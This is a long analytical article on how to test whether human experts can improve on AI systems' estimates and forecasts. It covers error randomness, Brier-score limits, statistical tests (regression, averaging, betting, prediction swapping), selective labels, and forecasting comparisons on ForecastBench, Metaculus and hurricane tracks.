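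In a comparison of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Questions counted as hard if the largest model reasoned about them for a long time. On easy questions, the larger models' remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the random share of error stayed the same or rose with model size, because size reduced systematic error faster than random error, but this trend was noisy.

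Some of the variation that the study counts as random could come from the worked examples in the prompt, which differed between runs on both sets of exam questions. An assessor that saw those examples might be able to predict that part of the variation.

Averaging several runs reduced random error, as the formula implies. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and the bias did not change. Averaging is often impossible when a model acts in the world, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone and repeated.

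GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly failed the same few questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which fits the finding for easy questions. More than 90% of its errors were on questions it failed on all four tries, compared with about half for the much weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

### The limit that randomness sets

Random error sets a limit that no forecaster can beat. If a model has a chance $q$ of answering a question correctly on any one run, a forecast of $p$ has an expected Brier score of

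$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

A better forecaster can reduce the first term to zero but cannot reduce the second. When $q$ is 0.7, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and a log loss of 0.61. If $q$ were 0.7 on every question, the forecaster's AUC would be 0.5, because nothing known in advance would distinguish the questions the model gets wrong from those it gets right.

This limit matters much more for some models than for others. Flash-Lite's results on repeated tries imply that the lowest possible Brier score for forecasts about it is about 0.08, compared with 0.21 for someone who knows only its average accuracy. For Astra, the lowest possible score is about 0.001, compared with 0.02. Chance therefore explains very little of the difficulty of predicting Astra's errors on short, easy questions, and a person or an assessor that found the pattern could predict almost all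 of them. Hägele and colleagues found that more of the error is random on long tasks, so errors there may have much less of a pattern to find.

### People, assessors and models on the same questions

No study seems to compare all three kinds of forecaster on the same items. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave a comparison between assessors and people to future work.

| Comparison on the same items | What studies found |
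|---|---|
| Assessor and the model's own confidence | Own confidence was better for GPT-3 on messy data |
| Generalized correctness model and the model's own confidence | The generalized model was much better for two models and slightly better for a third |
| People and other language models | Language models gained more from a model's explanations, but they predicted its answers, not its errors, and could decline to guess |
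| People and an assessor | No study found |

Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people could not reliably judge from a model's explanations whether a statement was correct, even when the model's internal probabilities were well calibrated. Participants judged finished explanations, so the result does not show how well they would have predicted errors from the questions alone.

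Comparing scores from separate studies would be misleading, because the AUC depends heavily on the mix of questions. The assessors that reached 0.84 had questions from 20 benchmarks to tell apart, while those that reached at most 0.7 had questions from only one. People might also do well on the larger mix, since an Olympiad problem is obviously harder than adding ten days to a date. A fair test would give people and the assessor the same unseen questions and the same examples of the model's past successes and failures.

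## Statistical tests of whether experts can improve on an AI's estimates

Someone who can tell that an AI system is likely to be wrong can't necessarily give a better answer. Epistemic efficiency concerns whether experts can give a better one, so testing it requires estimates from both the AI and the experts, and outcomes to compare them with.

Suppose an AI gives a 70% probability of yes to each of 100 yes/no questions, and the answer to 70 of them is yes. The AI is perfectly calibrated. An expert gives 90% to half of the same questions and 50% to the other half. The answer is yes to 45 questions in the first half and 25 in the second.

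| Questions | AI's Brier score | Expert's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, 45 yes | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 50 questions, 25 yes | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| All 100 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The AI is not efficient relative to this expert, who lowers its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. The expert sorted the questions into two halves, and the AI's probabilities were 20 points too low on one and 20 points too high on the other. These errors cancelled out, so the AI was well calibrated overall despite them. An expert who sorted the questions at random would get a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 tries.

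Both forecasters are well calibrated, so all of the improvement comes from the expert's better discrimination. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows how to separate calibration from discrimination in a Brier score.

### What to settle in advance

The organizers of a test have to choose the domain before they see any results. Otherwise, they could pick questions on which the experts happened to do better. They also have to name the experts and decide whether to test them individually or as a panel. A panel is harder for the AI to beat, because the average of several forecasts scores better than the forecasters do on average.

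The test should fix how much time and information the experts and the AI each get. Its designers must also decide whether to show the experts the AI's estimate first. The definition of efficiency allows this, but it may make the experts' forecasts less independent. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) studied the reverse case, testing whether language models could improve on forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. When the models saw the existing forecast, the improvement available from combining it with their own fell by about half. A good test would therefore record each expert's forecast before and after they see the AI's.

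The scoring rule should reward honest probabilities, as the Brier score and log loss do. Offering a prize to the winner undermines that incentive. MacKay points out that a forecaster in second place near the end of a tournament has a reason to exaggerate and hope for luck, so organizers should pay in proportion to the score.

Finally, the experts and the AI both have to record their predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. Researchers often test language models on past events because the answers are already available, but a model's training data may have covered those events. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model given a 2021 statement by the US central bank. The model doesn't need to infer from the statement that inflation is about to rise, because it can retrieve that fact from its training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) lists many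 forms of this leakage, which would make an AI look more efficient than it is. The safest remedy is to ask only about future events.

### Regressing the AI's errors on the experts' forecasts

If an AI is efficient, its disagreements with an expert should say nothing about its errors. Let $A_i$ be the AI's estimate on question $i$, $H_i$ the expert's, and $X_i$ the truth (1 for yes and 0 for no). A regression fits

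$$A_i - X_i = \alpha + \beta\,(A_i - H_i) + u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is whatever the disagreement leaves unexplained. For an efficient AI, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, apart from chance. In the example, $\beta$ is 1 with a standard error of about 0.2, which means that the AI should have moved all the way to the expert's forecast. A value of 0.5 would mean that it should have moved halfway.

Economists have long used simpler versions of this test that use only the forecasts and outcomes. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) warns that checking whether the average error is zero can miss errors that offset each other. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) simulated forecasts that were well calibrated but left out a relevant variable. These forecasts passed the basic test but failed a version that included the variable. The AI's estimates in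 the example also leave out a relevant variable, the expert's forecast.

The regression can fail to detect an expert who improves the AI's estimates on one kind of question and makes them worse on another, since the two effects may average to a slope of zero. Fitting a separate slope for each kind of question helps, as long as the organizers choose the kinds in advance.

An AI can also fail the test without having overlooked anything. If it predicts that a machine will break down and engineers repair the machine in response, the prediction will look too pessimistic. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows mathematically that even a rational forecaster makes predictable errors when people react to a forecast and the forecaster is unsure how they will react. The test works best for outcomes that nobody can change in response to the forecast, such as tomorrow's weather.

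### Averaging the two forecasts

Another test asks whether mixing in some of the expert's forecast improves the AI's. The mixture is $A + w(H-A)$, where $w$ is the weight on the expert. Tiwari and colleagues give the best weight and the resulting improvement in Brier score, which in this notation are

$$w^* = \frac{E[(X-A)(H-A)]}{E[(H-A)^2]}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{\big(E[(X-A)(H-A)]\big)^2}{E[(H-A)^2]}.$$

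The best weight is the slope of the regression above when its intercept is zero, so the two tests check for the same thing. The averaging test is stricter when the organizers set the weight using earlier questions and score the mixture on later ones. It then measures an improvement that people could have achieved.

An expert can pass this test even with a worse score than the AI. Suppose the expert in the example sorts the questions in the same way but exaggerates, giving 99% to the first half and 20% to the second. The expert's Brier score is then 0.219, slightly worse than the AI's 0.21. But a mixture of the two forecasts with 47% of the weight on the expert scores 0.173, almost as good as the original expert's score. Comparing only the expert's score with the AI's would miss this improvement.

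Tiwari and colleagues found this pattern in real data on 4,974 questions. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, yet adding the language models' forecasts improved the existing ones by 3.35%. They first corrected the calibration of the existing forecasts, using only earlier outcomes. This step also matters when testing experts, because an overconfident AI's estimates would improve if they were averaged with those of someone who answered 50% to every question.

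A single weight, like a single slope, cannot show differences between sources of forecasts. Tiwari and colleagues therefore estimated separate weights for each source, and pulled a source's weights towards the overall ones when that source had few resolved questions.

### Betting against the AI

Experts can also be tested by letting them bet against the AI's estimates. If the AI gives a 70% chance of yes, a ticket that pays €1 on yes costs 70 cents, and a ticket that pays €1 on no costs 30 cents. If the AI's probabilities are right, no betting system makes money on average, and an expert who starts with €1 and can't borrow has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. The expert can stop at any time, or continue for longer than planned, without invalidating the result. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the theory behind this kind of test.

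MacKay describes the Kelly rule for choosing how much to stake, which maximizes the expected logarithm of the bettor's money. Under this rule, if the price of yes is 70 cents, an expert who thinks yes is 90% likely stakes two-thirds of their money on yes, and one who thinks it is 50% likely stakes 29% on no. After each question, the expert's money is multiplied by the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the AI gave to it. Over the 100 questions in the example, €1 grows to about €26,000.

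The exaggerating expert, who knows just as much, would turn €1 into less than a tenth of a cent by following the same rule. Betting therefore tests both knowledge and the ability to choose the right stakes. If that expert halved every stake, a common precaution, the €1 would grow to about €10,700.

A large profit shows that the AI's probabilities were wrong, but it may not show expertise, because anyone who has noticed from the AI's record that it is overconfident can profit by betting against it. The test also works only when the AI states probabilities, not when it gives a single number such as a house price.

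### Scoring the overrides

Many workplaces already have the data for a fourth test, because their employees can override an AI's recommendations. If a workplace records the AI's original estimates, researchers can compare the AI's error with the employee's error on every case the employee changed. For example, if valuers change 200 of an AI's 1,000 house valuations, researchers can check whether the changes brought those 200 closer to the sale prices.

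A test of whether experts can improve on an AI's estimates has to count the correct answers they would overturn as well as the errors they would fix. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared an AI with a panel of 48 experts on 89 research pitches in management. The AI was right about 56 of them, and the experts were right about 13 of the 33 that it got wrong. Always choosing the right answer when the two disagreed would have raised accuracy from 63% to 78%. But nobody knew in advance which 13 pitches these were, and the experts were also wrong about 32 pitches that the AI got right. The paper therefore treats 78% as an upper limit, not as the accuracy a real procedure would achieve.

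People also override an AI because they want something different. A judge who releases more defendants than an algorithm recommends may be more lenient. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates leniency from skill by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the paper compares the rate of misconduct among them with the rate among the 80% whom the algorithm rates as safest. The rates will be the same if the judge differs from the algorithm only in leniency, and the judge's rate will be lower if the judge predicts misconduct better.

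This test misses any knowledge that experts don't act on. If an expert suspects an error but defers to the AI, there is no override to score. An expert who makes ten changes that improve the estimates and ten that worsen them by the same amount appears to know nothing, even if a colleague could have told the good changes from the bad.

### Swapping predictions between similar patients

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that needs no model of how experts think. If two cases are identical in the data an algorithm uses, and the expert has nothing to add, it shouldn't matter which of the expert's two predictions goes with which case.

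1. Pair up cases that have the same inputs, or nearly the same.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Calculate the expert's total error after the swaps, and repeat the coin tosses, for example 1,000 times.
4. Count how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones. If they almost never do, the expert knew something that the inputs don't contain.

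They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, uses nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and pulse. Patients were counted as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days.

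| Who decided | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score is more accurate than the doctors, but a test suggests that the doctors knew something about their patients beyond its nine inputs. The researchers compared 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have caused more errors in 42 pairs and fewer in only 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both patients had the same outcome. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, a result this lopsided would be as unlikely as getting at least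 42 heads in 44 coin tosses, which happens about once in 18 billion tries.

The doctors certainly had information beyond the AI's estimates, but it made little difference. Random swapping would have added about 40 errors among the 2,000 patients, raising the error rate by 2 percentage points. The test is good at detecting whether experts have useful information but much less informative about how to use it.

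The test also depends on several assumptions. One is that the paired cases are truly alike. When as many pairs as possible were used, 265 of the 1,808 did not match exactly, and such mismatches can wrongly make an expert look knowledgeable. Another is that the expert's prediction does not change the outcome. In these hospitals, a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, which reduces that problem but may not remove it.

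Researchers can hardly match cases on inputs when a language model reads each patient's whole file, because no two files are the same. Alur and colleagues note that researchers can instead match cases on the algorithm's prediction. This is the version that tests efficiency. In the example with 100 questions, any two questions form a valid pair because the AI gave 70% to every one.

### Better judgement or better information

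The doctors could talk to their patients and ask, for instance, whether they took blood thinners, which the risk score leaves out. An AI with the same information might have done as well as they did. Whether the AI's lack of this information should count against it depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital deciding whether to keep doctors involved should let them use everything they normally would, while a researcher who wants to compare reasoning should give both sides the same information.

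*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting partly collapsed lungs on 500 chest X-rays. The two groups did about equally well overall. On 148 of the X-rays, all eight algorithms gave a positive result, so their results couldn't distinguish between these patients. The radiologists saw only the same images but could partly tell these patients apart, correctly clearing between 19% and 48% of the healthy ones.

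The radiologists also missed some of the sick patients. The reported percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the algorithms were right about 106. The three radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. Replacing the algorithms' answers with a radiologist's would therefore have prevented at most one error, and whether this would have been better depends on how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to alarm a healthy one.

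### How many questions a test needs

Small improvements are hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose an expert's probabilities are correct and typically differ from the AI's by $\delta$. The expert's Brier score is then better than the AI's by $\delta^2$ on average, but over $n$ independent questions this difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of up to $\delta/\sqrt{n}$. In the example this limit is $0.2/\sqrt{100} = 0.02$, half the improvement of 0.04.

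The table gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, when outcomes are close to even.

| Typical difference between expert and AI | Improvement in Brier score | Questions needed to show that the AI is inefficient (regression) | Questions needed to show that the expert has a better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 50 | 200 |
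| 10 points | 0.01 | 200 | 800 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 800 | 3,100 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 4,900 | 20,000 |

Showing that the AI is inefficient takes only a quarter as many questions as showing that the expert scores better. If the AI's probabilities were right, an expert who departed from them by $\delta$ would score worse by $\delta^2$ on average, so even a tie is evidence against the AI's probabilities.

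Real comparisons need similarly large numbers of forecasts. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games, and the odds' advantage became clear only after about 10,000 games. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) used a simulation based on a football forecasting contest and found that the actual winner would have needed about 576 matches to have a 95% chance of winning, even if their probabilities had been exactly right. Few human experts would be willing to make that many forecasts.

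A test that finds no improvement does not show that the AI is efficient, so it is more informative to report how large an improvement the data can rule out. Tiwari and colleagues checked their result on 1,173 later questions and found a gain of 0.0023 (95% confidence interval −0.0004 to 0.0049). The true gain could be zero but is unlikely to be much above 0.005.

### Many experts and one lucky winner

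If 100 experts who cannot improve on an AI's estimates each take a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, about five will pass. Picking the top scorer afterwards is also an unreliable way to find the best expert. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 forecasters and 100 questions, in which the forecasters' typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often someone ranked around 100th in ability, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly correct probabilities, so their scores were similar. Among the many less accurate forecasters, a few scored higher because their errors happened to be in the direction of what occurred. Aldous assumed that forecasters make independent errors, but real forecasters who read the same news do not. The result was also weaker when even the best forecasters made sizeable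 errors.

The simplest remedy is to choose the best experts on one set of questions and test them on another. A betting test doesn't need a second set. If 1,000 experts start with €1 each and the AI's probabilities are right, their combined money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20,000. The expert in the example, who ended with €26,000, would have passed this threshold alone.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

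A bank never learns whether applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans, and a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. It affects every test above, because outcomes are missing mainly in cases where the human and the AI disagreed.

Suppose an AI recommends 100 loan applicants. The loan officer accepts 80 of them, of whom 8 default, and replaces the other 20 with applicants of their own choice, of whom 4 default. The officer's default rate is 12%. The AI's could be anything from 8% to 28%, depending on how many of the 20 rejected applicants would have defaulted. The officer improved on the AI's recommendations if that number is more than 4 and did worse if it is less, but nobody can know the number because those applicants never received the loans.

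One solution uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues use the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if those detained by strict judges had been released. This requires extrapolation, since even the most lenient judge detains some people. If all decision-makers refuse the same kind of case, nobody sees its outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual corrections then rest on an unreasonable assumption.

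Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, instead randomize whether the decision-maker sees the AI's advice. In the loan example, let $r$ be the share of all applicants who get a loan and default, $D$ the share whom officers refuse, and $T$ the unknown share who would default if they got a loan. Officers make two kinds of error: they approve people who default ($r$), and they refuse people who would have repaid ($D - (T - r)$). The total is

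$$r + D - (T - r) = 2r + D - T.$$

$T$ is unknown, but randomization makes it the same on average with and without advice, so it cancels out of the comparison. If advice raises refusals from 25% to 30% of applicants and lowers defaults from 12% to 10% of applicants, total errors rise by $2 \times (-2) + 5 = 1$ percentage point. Applicants must not know whether the officer saw the advice, because knowing could affect their behaviour.

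This design shows whether the AI improves the human's decisions. Testing for efficiency instead requires comparing the AI alone with the AI plus human corrections. For that comparison, the design gives only a range of possible answers, because officers in both groups refuse some people whom the AI would have approved, and the outcomes of approving them are never observed. To narrow the range without further assumptions, a bank would have to lend to some of these applicants at random and accept the losses, while a court would have to randomly release some people it considers dangerous, which it could hardly do.

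### An AI that changes during the test

A test with 800 questions about events a year away may still be running when the developer replaces the AI being tested. If the model is updated halfway through, the results combine the performance of two systems. To limit this problem, the organizers can collect all the AI's forecasts on the first day, keep using a fixed version for as long as the developer offers it, or choose questions that resolve within weeks. They should at least record which version made each forecast.

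Choe and Ramdas's method estimates which of two forecasters has been better on average so far. Both forecasters can change over time, and the organizers can check the results as they arrive. The conclusion remains valid after an update, but it may be weak evidence of how well the newest version forecasts.

### Testing a plan instead of an estimate

Instrumental efficiency is harder to test because a plan has to be compared with alternatives that nobody carried out, whereas an estimate can be compared with the truth. Records of past decisions rarely help. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) explains that bail data don't include the outcomes of decisions that judges didn't make, and that judges probably based their decisions partly on unrecorded facts. Experts can't settle the matter by judging which plan looks better either, because they would underrate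 a good plan if they couldn't see its advantages.

In chess, a grandmaster who thinks a program has made a mistake can set up the position again and play both moves many times against the same opponent, and everyone agrees on the goal. Yudkowsky defines instrumental efficiency by the agent's own preferences, which nobody can determine by inspecting a language model. A test outside games therefore has to assign the AI a goal, such as profit over the next year. If the AI then produces an inferior plan, it may have been pursuing a different goal.

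A fair contest would also let people see the AI's plan before they propose an alternative, because the question is whether they can think of something better. Both plans would have the same budget and follow the same rules, so that people couldn't win with an option the AI wasn't allowed to choose. The organizers would then carry out both plans, assigning them at random to many similar places that don't affect one another.

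Testing whether experts can improve on an AI's plan may require trying both plans in many places. Suppose an AI and a group of retail managers each write a plan for running a chain's shops, and profits in similar shops differ by about 10% for unrelated reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the managers' plan is 2% more profitable, the chain would need about 390 shops for each plan. This experiment would compare only one pair of plans, so a loss by the AI would show only that it had missed a better plan once. To find out whether people can systematically improve on the AI's plans, the chain would have to repeat the experiment with many new problems. No such experiment is possible for decisions that a company or government makes only once, such as whether to merge with a competitor.

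## Forecasting records for world events and weather

Forecasting offers the clearest evidence on whether experts can improve on an AI's estimates. People and AI systems both estimate a probability or a quantity before the answer exists, and the outcome later shows who was closer. Public records now cover several seasons of forecasts of world events and two seasons of forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model.

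### ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026

*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes ForecastBench, which gathers new questions about the future every day from nine sources and collects forecasts from people and AI systems. Its dataset questions come from five data sources on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. Its market questions come from four forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

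Superforecasters were clearly ahead at first. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that they had a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year. In a later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute put the gap between superforecasters and the best model at 0.017 and extrapolated that it would close in November 2026.

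The gap between AI systems and superforecasters may have closed earlier. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models, so its result reflects the whole system rather than any one language model.

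The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when superforecasters last answered ForecastBench's questions. The latest AI systems have answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust everyone's scores for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from two years ago. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because its business is superforecasting.

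ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current market price on market questions. *The copier line*, a critique from August 2026, calculates that simply copying this price would have beaten 442 of 527 forecasters, and that none demonstrably did better than the price. Matching the superforecasters on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how well an AI could forecast without relying on the traders who set the price.

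### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest that avoids both problems. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same season, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The bot team consists of the ten bots with the best results on other questions. Each team's forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

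The score on such a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of one team's probability for the actual outcome to the other team's. A lead of 20 points means the leading team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the other team did, such as 61% instead of 50%.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
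| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

In mid-2025, Metaculus saw no sign that the bots were catching up. A year later, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). The summer interval in the table is an approximation based on that p-value. It includes leads of several points for either side, so the "statistical tie" does not establish that the teams were equally good.

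The best bots are also far ahead of the rest. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that season, while nine had done so in the spring. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers and worse on the others. There were only 21 numerical questions, so this could easily be chance.

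The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by de Neufville, who works with Preseen, shows a bot leading the summer cup on 20 August, with a person second. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the cup before.

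Each cup has only about fifty questions, and more than a thousand people entered the spring cup, so winning takes luck as well as skill. Less specialized bots still do much worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that one of Metaculus's own bots, which combines Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news service, came 33rd among the 54 spring forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

### Why a tie does not show efficiency

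Two forecasters can have the same score because each knows something the other doesn't. Suppose the four kinds of question below are equally common.

| AI's forecast | Expert's forecast | How often the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 90% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.21. But the AI is 20 points too low when the expert says 70%, and 20 points too high when the expert says 30%. The expert can therefore predict the direction of all the AI's errors. Averaging the two forecasts lowers the Brier score to 0.19, and using the frequencies in the last column lowers it to 0.17.

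A tie can even be evidence against efficiency, since an efficient AI should clearly beat experts who often disagree with it. The spring contest's confidence interval allows a rough check, because it implies that the difference between the teams' scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. When disagreements are small, a team whose probabilities are right should lead by half the variance of the difference in log scores, which here is $0.18^2/2 \approx 0.016$, or 1.6 points. The bots instead trailed by 1.25 points. The shortfall of almost 3 points is about 1.6 standard errors, which suggests that the professionals had information the bots lacked but doesn't establish it.

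### Mixing human and AI forecasts

A more direct check is to mix human and AI forecasts and see whether the result beats the AI alone. That depends on whose forecasts are used. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that adding the market price did not improve its system's forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions. On a harder set from heavily traded markets, a mix with about a third of the weight on the AI and the rest on the price beat both. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar pattern: language models made larger corrections to forecasts from thin markets and small crowds than to those from busy markets and large crowds.

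In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested several models on 150 questions that had market prices. Starting on 14 September 2026, while the questions were still open, they recorded what four search services returned for them and repeated the searches every two days. After the outcomes were known, they gave the models the same recorded evidence, without the market price. The models were released before the questions opened, so they could not have learned the answers in training.

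The market had a Brier score of 0.176, and the best of these models, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 0.217. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was released after the outcomes, scored 0.208. Combining model forecasts with the market price gave slightly worse scores than the market alone, even when the market had more weight, so the models seem to have added little to what traders already knew. Traders also had a good deal of information that the models didn't. Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score improved by 0.018 when it could see the price, but its forecasts still differed from the market's by about half as much as before, and its score remained 0.010 worse.

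The models came within 0.004 of the market on ordinary sports bets. They trailed it most on questions about culture, such as album sales, review scores and awards. For one album, the highest first-week sales forecast in the search results was 46,000 copies, while traders gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. A trader who saw an AI's low estimate would have known to raise it.

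A language model that examined the largest gaps attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to missed public information as to misread evidence. One misreading concerned whether more than 225 ships would use the Panama Canal in a week, when the rules allowed at most 226. Three models put the chance at 43% to 60%, and the market put it at 6%.

Tao and colleagues tested simple agents that could not search for themselves. The more elaborate systems that lead the tournaments might find more of the missing facts. Bots can also trade, so market prices are not purely human forecasts. Still, a price from a busy market can improve the probabilities these models give, especially on questions about culture.

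Individual experts have a weaker record. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and models predicted the success of new ventures before anyone knew the results. No pairing of a person with a model, including the best expert with Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted better than Gemini alone. Mixing strong forecasters with weaker ones generally made the predictions worse. Giving the weaker forecaster little or no weight could avoid that, so the experts may still have had a small amount of useful information.

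Combining human and model forecasts also helps less when people and models make the same mistakes. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human forecasts of the effects found in 43 social science survey experiments with those of a GPT-5 model. The human and model errors had a correlation of 0.22, and adding the model's forecasts to rescaled human ones reduced the squared error by less than 3%. When the researchers prompted the model to reason as a contrarian, its forecasts got worse, but its errors became negatively correlated with people's and the reduction rose to 6%. People's squared error was little more than a third of the model's, so they could clearly improve its estimates of effect sizes.

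### Known biases in AI forecasts

The simplest way to correct a model's forecasts is to know which direction it tends to err in. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from 2024 about 568 resolved Metaculus questions. All three overestimated the probability of "yes", by an average of 7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so asking several models would not have removed the bias.

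Correcting the bias would not have made the models good forecasters. Subtracting 14 percentage points from every Gemini forecast would lower its Brier score from 0.182 to about 0.162, still almost twice the Metaculus community's 0.084. Most of the community's advantage over Gemini came from better forecasts on particular questions rather than from the lack of a general bias. The models had no access to news, and they may have seen some of the answers in training.

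Newer models are not all biased in the same direction. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-4o answered "no" too often when judging claims about future scientific results, and GPT-5.4 answered "yes" too often. A user who applied a correction learned from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 would have made its forecasts worse. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that 14 of 16 models favoured good outcomes over bad ones, while Anthropic's leading models leaned towards pessimism. It compared answers to paired questions with each other, not with actual outcomes, so it cannot show how large a correction any real forecast needs. No study seems to have measured these biases in the systems that now lead the Metaculus contests.

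### How hurricane forecasters use models

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a forecast of each storm's position and wind speed every six hours, for up to five days ahead. Its forecasters start from many models. According to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the main US weather model finishes its noon run about an hour too late for the forecast that begins at noon, universal time, and comes out at three o'clock. The forecasters instead use the model's six o'clock run, adjusted to match the storm's present position and strength. They also consult averages of several models, and some of these averages give more weight to the models with the best past results.

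AI models became part of this process in 2025. According to the National Weather Service, forecasters first tested the new models, then began to use them as guidance as they gained experience during the season. Because forecasters could see DeepMind's forecast and many others before issuing the official one, comparing the official forecast with DeepMind's tests whether their adjustments helped, rather than how well people forecast independently.

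Cangialosi and colleagues compare the official forecasts only with model versions that were ready in time for the forecasters to use. Their results for 2025 differ between a storm's track (its path) and its intensity (its wind speed).

| | Atlantic | Eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Track | DeepMind slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead | DeepMind better from 48 to 120 hours ahead |
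| Intensity | Official errors larger than the five-year average, in a difficult season | Official forecasts about as good as the best combinations of models |
| Rapid strengthening | Official forecasts better than model guidance | Official forecasts better than model guidance |

### DeepMind's lead on tracks

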